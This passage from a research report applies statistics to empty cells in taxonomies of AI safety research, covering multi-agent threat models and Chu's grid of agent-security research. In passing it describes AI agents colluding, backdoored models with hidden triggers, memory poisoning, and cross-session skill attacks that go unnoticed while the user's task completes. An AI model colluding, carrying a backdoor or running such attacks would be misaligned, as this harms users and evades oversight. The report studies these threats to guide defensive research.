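The many-systems row would be much fuller today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can do the work better, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to competitors that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state shares out the wealth from AI, people come to rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

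Kulveit and colleagues write that this drift can occur while every AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", so their account does not need goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind's team might have filed it under specification gaming, because a goal such as higher profit leaves out most of what people want, but that cell already had entries, including Critch's.

Chin describes gradual loss of control similarly, as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. In Chin's pathway, capable AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to survive. None of these steps requires a particular fault in training, and much of Chin's remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and to meet people's economic needs.

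*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios as a group and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. That objection matters to anyone deciding how worried to be, but the cell still counts as filled, because a grid of threat models records what people have proposed, including proposals that may be wrong.

Hammond and colleagues come closer to covering the column for goal misgeneralisation. They point out that other agents are a key source of distribution shift, which also exposes misgeneralised goals. An AI negotiator trained against too narrow a range of opponents could become catastrophically overconfident when it meets a new one. But overconfidence is a failure of ability, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the system remains capable and pursues the wrong goal. They also discuss goals that emerge only in a group. Moderation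 bots on a social network might together shift users' political views, even though each bot only filters content or increases engagement. The group would then have an unintended goal that no single bot need have learned in training.

They go no further because they exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and they say this includes the problem of alignment. If a reader searched their long report for goal misgeneralisation among interacting agents and found little, that would mostly be because of this exclusion.

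*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is the most promising candidate for the blank cell because it covers both subjects in one framework. It discusses goal misgeneralisation as a problem of individual models. It separately discusses "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that seem aligned on their own begin to collude when they interact. In the paper's market example, AI sellers divide up the products between them without anyone telling them to. But each seller is pursuing the goal its owner assigned, so the collusion does not begin with a misgeneralised goal.

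Pierucci and colleagues propose a remedy that is more general than their threat models. They want to monitor agents as they run, and to use rewards and penalties to make following the rules each agent's best option. If that worked, it could help with both misgeneralised goals and collusion. Their work could therefore reasonably fill several cells in a grid of threats and methods, but it does not fill the cell marked with a question mark in DeepMind's grid of causes and paths.

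Experiments on groups of language models have also become common, and many of the papers use "misalignment" in a different sense. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), copies of a model tried to agree on one of two words. The researchers compared the copies' initial preference with the group's choice over 1,000 runs, and some groups settled on the word their members had initially liked less. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar effect with opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked for its view. Depending on the model and the pair of opinions, some groups ended up with the opposite opinion to the one they would have reached from an even split.

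In both experiments, the groups departed from their own members' tendencies, whereas goal misgeneralisation means departing from what the developers intended. A habit of following the majority might be misgeneralised from training, but neither experiment traces the habit's origin.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could become less cooperative because of the other models it interacts with, which fits neither column. The researchers gave some models benevolent instructions and others malicious ones, had them play repeated three-player games that reward selfishness, and assessed their traits before and after. If a model changes in this way, the cause is the interaction, and its training feedback may have been fine. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) similarly warns that well-behaved agents could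 become subservient to manipulative ones. DeepMind's team was probably right that the row needs other causes.

Research on goal misgeneralisation has mostly focused on individual agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents trained in more than 100 ways, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether the training predicts their later behaviour. It examines what a single agent has learned but not what happens when many such agents depend on one another.

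### Does the technical cause matter when many systems interact?

The question marks may mean that the column distinctions don't matter in the bottom row. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, who include several members of the 2022 team, now put most such cases under "structural risks". They define these as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safeguards. They name incentives and culture as the main drivers, and they leave structural risks out of their plan because an AI developer can do much less about them. Kulveit and colleagues agree that aligning individual systems is not enough. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives produce disastrous outcomes.

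If they are right, sorting the row by the cause of misalignment is a mistake, because the catastrophe could happen even if no single system is misaligned. The row should then be one wide cell, like operationalisation in Reuel and colleagues' grid, and work by Critch, Christiano and Kulveit would fill it.

*Threat Model Literature Review* reports an objection that supports the opposite reading. Some commenters thought that the kinds of failure Critch describes would no longer threaten humanity's existence once developers could reliably align one AI system with one person. Presumably, people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would notice the danger and agree to stop. Critch replied that the central problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, so people have to solve both cooperation and alignment. But if the commenters are even partly right, the technical cause matters a great deal,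 because the coin experiment shows that fixing specification gaming can leave goal misgeneralisation unsolved.

The definition of structural risk also allows for technical causes, because it concerns changes to only one system. Suppose a thousand companies use copies of a model that has a misgeneralised goal. Correcting one copy would achieve almost nothing, but correcting the training could fix them all. Hammond and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence, in which a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

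Describing an account that would belong in the cell also favours the second reading. This is the same test one would use for a combination that might be impossible. In one such account, a developer trains a purchasing agent by having it bargain with people, and rewards only the deals that a careful buyer would accept. In training, those deals also leave both sides content, so the agent learns to seek agreement. It later negotiates mostly with copies of itself. The copies are skilled at reaching agreement and do so on almost any terms, including rising prices and long contracts that nobody can leave. Food and electricity suppliers come to rely on them, and no company can withdraw alone.

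The feedback was good, and the agents kept their ability but not the intended goal, so the cause is goal misgeneralisation. The harm comes from interactions between systems that people cannot easily stop. A serious threat model would have to supply the many missing steps between expensive contracts and an existential catastrophe. Still, existing work does not cover the case. Critch's account would suggest easing competition between companies, which would not change what the agents had learned. A test of one agent against human negotiators would not reveal the problem. Developers would probably need to train and test the agents against each other, which would require new experiments.

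Of the two cells with question marks, the one for both causes is therefore largely covered, because Christiano's second story fits it and a second cause is easy to add to Critch's. The cell for goal misgeneralisation alone could be filled, but none of the later works described here contains a full account that belongs in it. This gap is smaller than it looks, because the gradual loss of human influence, the subject of much of the new writing, does not depend on the column.

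A revised table could divide the bottom row by whether the catastrophe would still happen if every AI system were aligned. One wide cell is enough for catastrophes that would. The columns for technical causes would apply only to the others, where a blank would be much easier to interpret.

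## How many cells would be empty by chance or through missed papers?

Some cells are empty only because a grid has too few papers to fill it. DeepMind's table of threat models sorted ten accounts into six cells. If each account had been equally likely to land in any cell, a given cell would have had a (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, chance of staying empty. On average, about one of the six cells would have been blank by chance, compared with two in the actual table.

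### Too few papers for the grid

The same reasoning works for any grid. Suppose n papers fall into the cells independently, and a given cell has probability p of receiving each one.

1. One paper misses the cell with probability 1 − p.
2. All n papers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The sum of (1 − p)ⁿ over all the cells is the expected number of empty ones, even if p differs from cell to cell.

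A grid of 20 threats by 15 methods has 300 cells. If each of 200 papers lands in one cell at random, with every cell equally likely, a given cell stays empty with probability (299/300)²⁰⁰, or about 0.513. The expected number of empty cells is 300 × 0.513, or about 154. In nearly all random placements, the count would be within about ten of that, so finding 150 or 160 empty cells is not evidence that researchers are avoiding anything.

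Real research is spread less evenly, which leaves more cells empty. If half the papers fall in 30 popular cells and the other half in the remaining 270, the expected number of empty cells rises to 187. Teams also often publish more than once on the same combination, which leaves other cells empty too. Even with an even spread, it would take about 1,700 papers to bring the expected number of empty cells in this grid below one.

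Anyone can create more blanks by splitting categories. The research in this table is the same 200 papers throughout, spread evenly:

| Grid | Cells | Expected empty cells | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 15 | 150 | 39 | 26% |
| 20 by 15 | 300 | 154 | 51% |
| 40 by 15 | 600 | 430 | 72% |
| 40 by 30 | 1,200 | 1,016 | 85% |

At least 1,000 cells in the largest grid must be empty, because 200 papers with one label each can fill at most 200. Dividing every threat and every method in two would raise the number of apparent gaps from 154 to 1,016 without adding any information about the field.

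A quick check is to merge a blank's row with the most similar row and see whether the merged cell is still empty. If "jailbreaking by role-play" has no interpretability papers but "jailbreaking" has several, the blank probably came from splitting the category. Merging can also hide a real gap, so a blank that disappears is still worth considering if the two categories call for different work.

### What row and column totals predict

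An even spread is a crude baseline because some threats and methods attract far more work than others. Row and column totals give a better one. If a fifth of all papers use red-teaming, and the choice of method has nothing to do with the threat, then about a fifth of the papers on any threat should use it. The expected count in a cell is therefore:

m = row total × column total / grand total

If counts vary around m as a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events, the chance of finding none is e⁻ᵐ. The invented grid of 60 papers at the start of this report had three blank cells:

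| Empty cell | Row total | Column total | Expected papers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking, training on human feedback | 24 | 12 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Sandbagging, monitoring | 10 | 8 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Stripped safeguards, monitoring | 7 | 8 | 0.9 | 39% |

The Poisson figures are slightly too high for a grid this small. For sandbagging, for example, a calculation that holds both totals fixed gives 21%.

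Only the first blank needs an explanation other than chance, and papers already cover that combination but are listed one column away, under red-teaming. Chance is enough to explain the sandbagging cell, the only one open to new work. The calculation can show that a zero probably has a cause other than chance, but not that the cause is neglect. A project could still be worthwhile in a cell that was likely to be empty by chance. The third cell is an impossible combination, and a stricter calculation would leave it out, which would slightly raise the expected count for sandbagging and monitoring.

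The totals also help a reader interpret a blank. If a threat has three papers and the grid has 15 methods, at least 12 cells in that row must be empty. Listing 12 gaps in this thin row would repeat a single finding, that few people study the threat. Similarly, a new or unpopular method will have a thin column, with few entries against any threat. A thin intersection is a cell where a busy row meets a busy column and the count is still far below what the totals predict. Of these patterns, only a thin intersection gives information about the combination of threat and method.

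Both question marks in DeepMind's table were in the row for interacting systems, which had three cells but only two accounts, so at least one cell had to be blank. The expected number of accounts was 1.0 for the cell with both technical causes and 0.4 for the cell with goal misgeneralisation alone, so their chances of being empty were 37% and 67%. Those numbers are consistent with researchers having written little about interacting systems in general.

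A blank has less than a 5% chance of arising by accident only if its expected count is at least 3. Testing all 300 cells of a grid requires a correction for multiple comparisons, like the one Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied. Dividing the 5% by 300 raises the required count to 8.7. With 200 papers, the average expected count per cell is 0.67, so hardly any blank in such a grid could meet that threshold.

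A published table shows the same problem. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, sorted all 144 papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing into six topics. Some papers count under more than one topic, so there are 153 entries. Seven of the 36 combinations of topic and year have none, and the totals give these expectations:

| Topic | Year | Expected entries | Chance of none |
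|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2022 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Truthfulness | 2021 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Robustness | 2022 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Robustness | 2021 | 1.4 | 24% |
| Privacy | 2024 | 1.3 | 27% |
| Ethics and safety | 2021 | 1.0 | 35% |
| Privacy | 2022 | 0.5 | 59% |

None of these zeros is convincing alone, mostly because the workshop published only eight papers in each of its first two years. Together, those years should have had 4.2 entries on truthfulness, and the chance of none is 1.5%. This supports Gupta and colleagues, who connect the topic's later growth with the arrival of chatbots that invent facts. The pooled figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the zeros are themselves a reason to pool these years, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an independent reason to separate them from later years.

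They also describe privacy as declining from its 2023 peak to zero in 2024. Only 1.3 entries were expected in 2024, so the zero is weak evidence of a decline. The 2023 count is more unusual, with six privacy papers when 1.7 would be expected from the totals.

### Papers the search missed

The calculations so far assume that the search behind a grid found every relevant paper. Suppose it finds each one with probability r, its recall. A cell that holds k papers then looks empty if the search misses all of them, which has probability (1 − r)ᵏ. At a recall of 80%, a cell with one paper looks empty 20% of the time and a cell with two papers 4% of the time. At a recall of 50%, these figures rise to 50% and 25%.

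A reader who sees a blank doesn't know k, but can estimate the chance that the cell is truly empty. If the true count is Poisson with mean m, the numbers of papers the search finds and misses are independent Poisson counts with means mr and m(1 − r). A blank means the first count is zero, so the chance that the cell is truly empty is the chance that the second is also zero, e^(−m(1 − r)).

For m = 2 and r = 0.5, this is e⁻¹, or 37%, so nearly two thirds of such blanks would contain work. Other values give:

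| Papers expected in the cell | Recall 50% | Recall 80% | Recall 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 37% | 67% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 37% | 78% |

The effect is large across a whole grid. In the earlier example, 200 papers left 154 of 300 cells empty. If 400 papers existed and the search had found only half of them, we would expect only 79 cells to be truly empty. The other 75 apparent gaps would each contain at least one missed paper.

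The bottom row of the table seems to imply that thin intersections, the most interesting blanks, are the least trustworthy. That is only true if nothing is special about the cell. Suppose 1,000 cells each look as if they should hold five papers, but in 100 of them nobody works at all, perhaps because the work is too hard. With a recall of 80%:

- All 100 of those cells look empty.
- Of the other 900, about 16 look empty, and 6 of these really are.

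So about 106 of 116 blanks, or 91%, would be truly empty, instead of 37%. A search with good recall is very unlikely to miss five papers at once, so a special reason is the better explanation for the blank. With two expected papers and a recall of 50%, the same assumption raises the figure only from 37% to 51%.

These formulas also assume that the search misses papers independently, which is often false. If specialists use a word that the search terms leave out, the search can miss everything they wrote, so recall can be 90% over the whole grid but near zero in one cell. Databases can also omit whole groups of papers. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found that it contained none from Anthropic. If they had used only OpenAlex, every topic would have had a blank for Anthropic, whatever the company had published. They added the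 missing papers from the company's website and an earlier dataset.

### How a coding error emptied a category

That dataset came from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its picture of the field is now mainly of historical interest, but the dataset offers a rare chance to compare a list of blanks before and after a correction.

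Delaney, Guest and Williams wanted to know which kinds of safety research the leading AI companies were doing, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid paying for the same work. They drew up 11 categories after reading existing research agendas and consulting experts. They collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if it could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and if it either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at the company. They went through the websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for safety-related words in titles. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

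The first version contained 61 papers and had three empty categories. The institute later found that a coding issue had excluded relevant papers, and the corrected version of 25 September 2024 contains 80:

| Category | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | 8 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 |
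| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 |

Unlearning here means removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon, from a model. Model organisms are simple systems that researchers build to show a fault, such as deception, so they can study it. Control means preventing harm from a model even if its aims are bad.

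More than half of the 19 recovered papers were about human feedback, where they didn't change anyone's view of the field. The two on unlearning filled a cell that had been blank. The first version had included 61 of the 80 papers in the corrected version, a recall of 76%. If the error had dropped papers at random, a category with two papers would have lost both only about 6% of the time. But five categories had between one and three papers, and the chance that at least one of them would lose all its papers was about a third. An error of this size should therefore produce a false blank fairly often, though nobody can predict where.

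Correcting the mistaken zero for unlearning did not change the main conclusion, because Delaney and colleagues had not relied on the counts alone. Both versions named multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design as categories that might progress slowly without outside money, and neither named unlearning, even when its count was zero. They had also asked how far each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Unlearning could help companies comply with European rules on erasing personal data, for example, so they expected more research on it. In multi-agent safety, it can be unclear whose system is to blame when several interact badly, which weakens the incentive to study the problem.

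The correction fixed the program but did not change the search rules. A month later, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the study was missing about half of the team's output from the period. Conmy listed two blog posts and five papers, two of which counted only under a broad definition of interpretability.

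Delaney answered that both searches had missed most of the papers, because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. Delaney declined to add them, since adding papers for one team after a complaint would be ad hoc and would make the companies harder to compare. That is a fair reason to leave the table unchanged, but the missing papers make it a worse guide to how much work exists.

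Anthropic's website listed its short "Circuits Updates" as papers, so Delaney and colleagues counted them. Conmy thought DeepMind's blog posts were of a comparable standard, but DeepMind had not called them papers. Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, and some of that lead may come from differences in what each company calls a paper.

A recall of 50% matters a great deal for categories with no papers, but it hardly matters for one with 19, which nobody would mistake for neglected. Delaney and colleagues knew of relevant work by DeepMind on multi-agent safety, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for behaviour such as cooperation among several agents. This work didn't qualify for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title, "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search words. They say the zero understates how much the companies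 were doing. The count for unlearning also depended on scope, because they left out company papers on removing individuals' data as less relevant to large-scale risks.

Some work is never published. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make a system more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Researchers may also not want to go to the trouble of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues expected secrecy to vary by subject. Robustness research can show attackers which defences they face, so companies have good reason to keep it private, while interpretability research is comparatively safe to publish.

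Secrecy lowers recall because no search can find unpublished work. If a company publishes a share s of its work and a search finds a share r of what it publishes, the search finds s × r of all the work. For example, if the company published half its work and the search had the first version's recall of 76%, the search would find 38%. Nobody outside the company knows s, and if s differs between subjects, even the ranking of categories may be wrong.

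Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it doesn't measure their quality and can miss valuable research that companies release in other forms. Another commenter asked for a flowchart of how the papers were collected, as in other reviews of this kind. A chart with numbers at each step would have shown where papers were dropping out. Strauss and colleagues reused the Anthropic and OpenAI parts of the data, so a paper missing from those parts could also be missing from their counts, unless their own search found it.

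### When a language model sorts the papers

A grid can have a false blank even when the search finds the relevant paper, if someone files it in the wrong cell. Language models increasingly do this filing. Delaney and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest categories and then reviewed its suggestions by hand. Conmy noticed two papers that GPT-4o had wrongly labelled as interpretability, and Delaney replied that the review had already moved one to human feedback and the other to safety by design. Safety by design had only two papers, so without the review, half of the category could have ended up under interpretability.

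Newer models still find some boundaries hard. In the workshop study, one of Gupta's team labelled all 144 papers from their titles and abstracts, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0. These are the values of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Topic | Sonnet 5 and human | Nova Lite 2.0 and human |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fairness and bias | 0.89 | 0.78 |
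| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Explainability | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Truthfulness | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Ethics and safety | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The models and the human agreed least on the safety category. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to overlapping concepts, since a paper on attacks that weaken a model's safeguards concerns both robustness and safety. They also report that Sonnet 5 matched the human on 92.2% of decisions. Each paper needs six decisions, so if these were independent, Sonnet 5 would match the human on all six for only about 61% of papers (0.922⁶ ≈ 0.61). The human and both models agreed on every label for 60% of the papers.

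Misfiling is more likely when a grid has two axes, because a paper must be classified correctly on both. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tested a language model on AI risks that people had already sorted into seven classes, and the model chose the same class 83% of the time. If a model did equally well on both axes of a grid, and its mistakes on one were unrelated to its mistakes on the other, it would put 69% of papers (0.83²) in the right cell. The mistakes also follow a pattern. The model filed the risk of an ideal system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators" under malicious use, while the human coders had put it under system safety and failures. If a model regularly makes the same choice in such cases, papers that belong in one cell will end up in its neighbour.

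Finer grids make this worse, because splitting a category spreads the papers more thinly and can also lead to more mistaken labels. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists trouble with a growing number of categories among the recurring errors of language models. Poor records are another cause of mistaken labels. For *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining* (2026), researchers read 100 texts that the model Llama 3.1 had misclassified and found that some had no abstract and others had very short ones, some of only four or five words. Strauss and colleagues, whose model also worked from titles and abstracts, were still missing 92 abstracts in their final dataset.

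Human coders can be unreliable too. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, the model's agreement with human coders on whether a passage mentioned a risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while agreement between the humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. So for some tasks, replacing the model with a person would not make the cells more reliable.

Good agreement can still hide a bad count, as *Not in My Backyard* (2025) warns about coding social bias in text. Suppose 20 of 200 papers belong in a category, and a model finds 12 of them and adds none by mistake. It agrees with the human labels on 96% of papers, with a respectable kappa of 0.73, but misses 40% of the papers in the category. Anyone checking a grid should compare the totals for each category as well as the agreement scores.

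Models also put papers into cells where they don't belong, which can hide a real gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through this problem for rare kinds of forbidden content online. If 25 of 5,000 papers are on a rare topic, a model that correctly identifies 90% of them and wrongly adds 1% of the others will assign about 72 papers to the topic, about 50 of them by mistake. If no papers were on the topic, the model would still assign about 50 to it.

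Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the reported share is 1.445%, and (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) recovers the true 0.5%. The false-positive rate is hard to measure because, at 1%, a hand check of 100 papers that don't belong would find only one mistake on average. Most of the study's checking effort therefore goes into items that don't belong.

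To estimate how many papers a model has missed, somebody has to read a sample of those it rejected. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) did this after using a language model to pick out biology papers. It checked the model's decisions against those of people who read 150 accepted and 150 rejected abstracts without knowing which were which. Of the accepted papers, 95% were biology, and 89% of the rejected ones were not.

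That means 11% of the rejected papers belonged. Recall depends on how many papers the model rejected. If it accepted 1,000 papers and rejected 1,000, it found 950 biology papers and missed 110, a recall of 90%. If it rejected 5,000, it missed 550, and recall falls to 63%. A broad search for a narrow topic produces many rejected papers, so even a small error rate among them can explain an empty cell.

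*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes ways to correct a model's counts using a random sample labelled by people. Using only the human labels avoids the model's bias but gives imprecise results, because the sample is small. Better methods use the sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust its labels for the whole collection. These help most with large categories. A random sample of 300 papers could contain none from a cell that holds 1% of the collection, which would be 100 papers out of 10,000. The chance of missing a cell of that size is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). For a single empty cell, searching the neighbouring categories or asking somebody who works on the subject is likely to be quicker and more informative.

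## What do the blanks in one published grid show when they are checked?

*From Stateless Queries to Autonomous Actions* (Chu, 2026) maps research on the security of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools, keep memories and work with other agents. The survey is well suited to checking because Chu gives the count for every cell, explains the sorting rules and releases a file listing where each paper went.

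### Seven layers and four time scales

The rows are layers, meaning parts of an agent system that an attacker can target:

- **Foundation:** the trained model itself.
- **Cognitive:** its reasoning and plans while it works.
- **Memory:** what it stores and looks up later.
- **Tools:** the software it operates and the results it gets back.
- **Coordination:** its messages to and from other agents.
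- **Ecosystem:** components that come from elsewhere, such as add-on tools and downloaded models.
- **Governance:** the records and oversight that let people find out what an agent did and who is responsible.

The columns are time scales that measure the delay between when someone plants an attack and when it does harm. An instant attack works within a single run of the model, and a same-session attack works before the session ends. In a cross-session attack, the agent saves something harmful to memory and acts on it in a later session. The last column covers both drift and dormant attacks. In drift, behaviour gradually worsens without anyone planting anything. In a dormant attack, someone hides a backdoor in the model during training, and it does nothing until a trigger appears.

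Chu sorted 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026. A paper could go into more than one cell, so there are 144 assignments:

| Layer | Instant | Same session | Cross-session | Drift or dormant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Tools | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
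| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 63 | 42 | 21 | 18 | 144 |

The six cells in the bottom right corner, where the last three layers meet the two slowest time scales, hold 9 assignments, or 6.3%. Chu's main claim is that this corner contains the most severe threats and that research effort therefore falls as severity rises. In a second map, which shows defences, 7 of the 28 cells are empty.

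### What the row and column totals predict

The corner holds 9 assignments, close to the number expected from the totals for its layers and time scales. The last three layers have 38 of the 144 assignments and the two slowest time scales have 39, so the expected count is 38 × 39 / 144 = 10.3. The 9 looks like a large shortage only when compared with the roughly 31 that an even spread would put there. These comparisons and the other expected counts below are this report's own analysis of Chu's figures.

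| Cell in the corner | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, cross-session | 2.2 | 3 |
| Coordination, drift or dormant | 1.9 | 1 |
| Ecosystem, cross-session | 1.8 | 1 |
| Ecosystem, drift or dormant | 1.5 | 0 |
| Governance, cross-session | 1.6 | 1 |
| Governance, drift or dormant | 1.4 | 3 |
| Whole corner | 10.3 | 9 |

The corner has about 22 fewer assignments than an even spread would give it. Nearly 21 of those are missing because its rows and columns have few assignments overall, and little more than one because of how layer and time scale combine. If layer and time scale were independent, a corner with these row and column totals would still hold nine or fewer assignments about 37% of the time. It would have to hold six or fewer for the shortfall to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

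The grid's single empty cell is not surprising either, because the expected number, given the totals, is about 1.5. That cell, which pairs the ecosystem with drift or dormant attacks, had a 22% chance of being empty.

Chu points out that the corner contains less work than it appears to, because two of the three papers assigned to governance and the slowest attacks are really about models. Without those two assignments, the corner's count would be 7, against an expected 9.4. A count that low would still occur by chance about 21% of the time.

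The survey's growth also adds little evidence that the gap is structural. An earlier version had 94 papers and 120 assignments, 8 of them in the corner. The update added 24 assignments, only one of them in the corner, and Chu takes this as confirmation that the gap is structural. But at the earlier rate, we would expect only 1.6 of the 24 to be there, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about half.

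### How much of the claim is left

Two simpler findings still hold. Researchers have written comparatively little about the last three layers, which make up 43% of the rows but have 26% of the assignments, and about slow attacks, which make up half the columns but have 27%. The corner has few assignments because it belongs to both groups. Someone who wanted to correct this could support work on any slow attack or on any of the three layers, and would have no particular reason to require both.

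Nine assignments could still be far too few if the corner contains the worst threats. But Chu does not rate the severity of each cell, so the grid cannot show that more severe threats get less effort. The argument that they do relies on three examples of severe threats: agents that secretly collude, corrupted long-term memory, and agents whose own goals are misaligned. Only misalignment is in the corner. Other parts of the survey place corrupted memory in the memory row and collusion in the two fastest columns of the coordination row. The survey also describes a real ecosystem attack, in which a malicious add-on secretly copied users' outgoing email, but Chu classes it as same-session, so it is outside the corner too.

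### Sensitivity and sorting

Chu checked whether the 6.3% depends on a few papers or labels by removing each paper in turn, repeatedly dropping a random tenth of the papers, changing cell labels at random, and leaving out one type of paper at a time, such as surveys. The corner's share stayed between about 4.8% and 8.3%, which is good evidence that a few mistakes did not create the low share. The tests don't show that the corner is unusually sparse, because the 7.1% predicted from the totals is also in that range.

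Random changes also cannot reveal a consistent bias in the sorting, as Chu acknowledges. One person assigned all the papers, and nobody measured how often a second person would agree. When the right cell was unclear, the rule was to choose the lower-numbered layer and the faster time scale. Chu calls this rule conservative, but it moves doubtful papers away from the corner and so favours the survey's conclusion. The effect is probably small, because when Chu tried other labels for the eight most doubtful papers, the corner changed by at most two assignments.

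Another rule has the opposite effect. For the earlier version, Chu included eight papers from early 2025 because they addressed the corner, even though they had too few citations to qualify. The corner held only eight assignments at the time, so if all eight papers were counted there, it would have been empty under the usual citation rule.

### The seven cells without a defence

The map of defences is based on a much smaller set of 15 papers, which Chu sorted into 15 classes, such as filtering, memory checks and human review. Each class covers one or more layers and time scales, which produces 43 entries in the 28 cells. The same formula gives roughly eight blanks for these totals, and the map has seven. This estimate is rough because one class often covers several neighbouring cells, but it means that seven blanks are about what such a small collection would produce.

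To learn more, we have to compare the seven cells with the survey's own definitions:

| Cell without a defence | Papers in the count table | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, same session | 9 | Possible, and partly covered by existing filters |
| Foundation, cross-session | 4 | Close to impossible as defined |
| Foundation, drift or dormant | 6 | Defences filed under the cognitive layer |
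| Tools, drift or dormant | 3 | Defences belong to other layers |
| Coordination, drift or dormant | 1 | The survey is inconsistent about this cell |
| Ecosystem, cross-session | 1 | Possible, and only partly covered by memory checks |
| Ecosystem, drift or dormant | 0 | Work and defences filed under other layers |

Chu writes that three of the seven undefended cells contain documented attacks: the tools and coordination cells, and the ecosystem's cross-session cell. The count table has papers in six of the seven, but these may not all describe attacks, since the table also counts defences, benchmarks and surveys. By the survey's own coding, though, at least five of the cells contain documented attacks. One of its worked examples is an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and Chu assigns it to two more of the seven,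 the foundation layer's cross-session and dormant cells. The higher count would make the lack of defences more worrying if the blanks were real.

According to Chu, memory is the only layer with a native cross-session attack surface. Under the grid's written rule, a paper belongs in the cross-session column only if an agent writes something to memory that takes effect in a later session. A harmful change to the trained model itself belongs in the last column. This leaves almost nothing that could be both a foundation attack and a cross-session one. Chu put Hubinger and colleagues' experiment in that cell because a trained model persists from one session to the next, but that is a looser rule. Under the written rule, the lack of a defence in this cell is not a research gap, because there is almost nothing to defend against.

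The ecosystem cell is different, because a bad add-on could cause an agent to save something harmful. Whether memory checks cover this case depends on where the agent saves it. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) studies add-on skills that leave harmful material in files or other saved work, which a different skill uses in a later session. Attacks succeeded 47% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent. In 834 of 1,890 runs (44%), the agent completed both the user's task and the whole attack chain, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

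Clearing the agent's conversation history did not necessarily help, because the harmful material was in the saved work. A defence that inspects only a memory database could miss it for the same reason, so this case needs its own experiments under the transfer test. This blank looks the most like a real gap of the seven, although the study appeared in October 2026 and researchers have evidently started to fill it.

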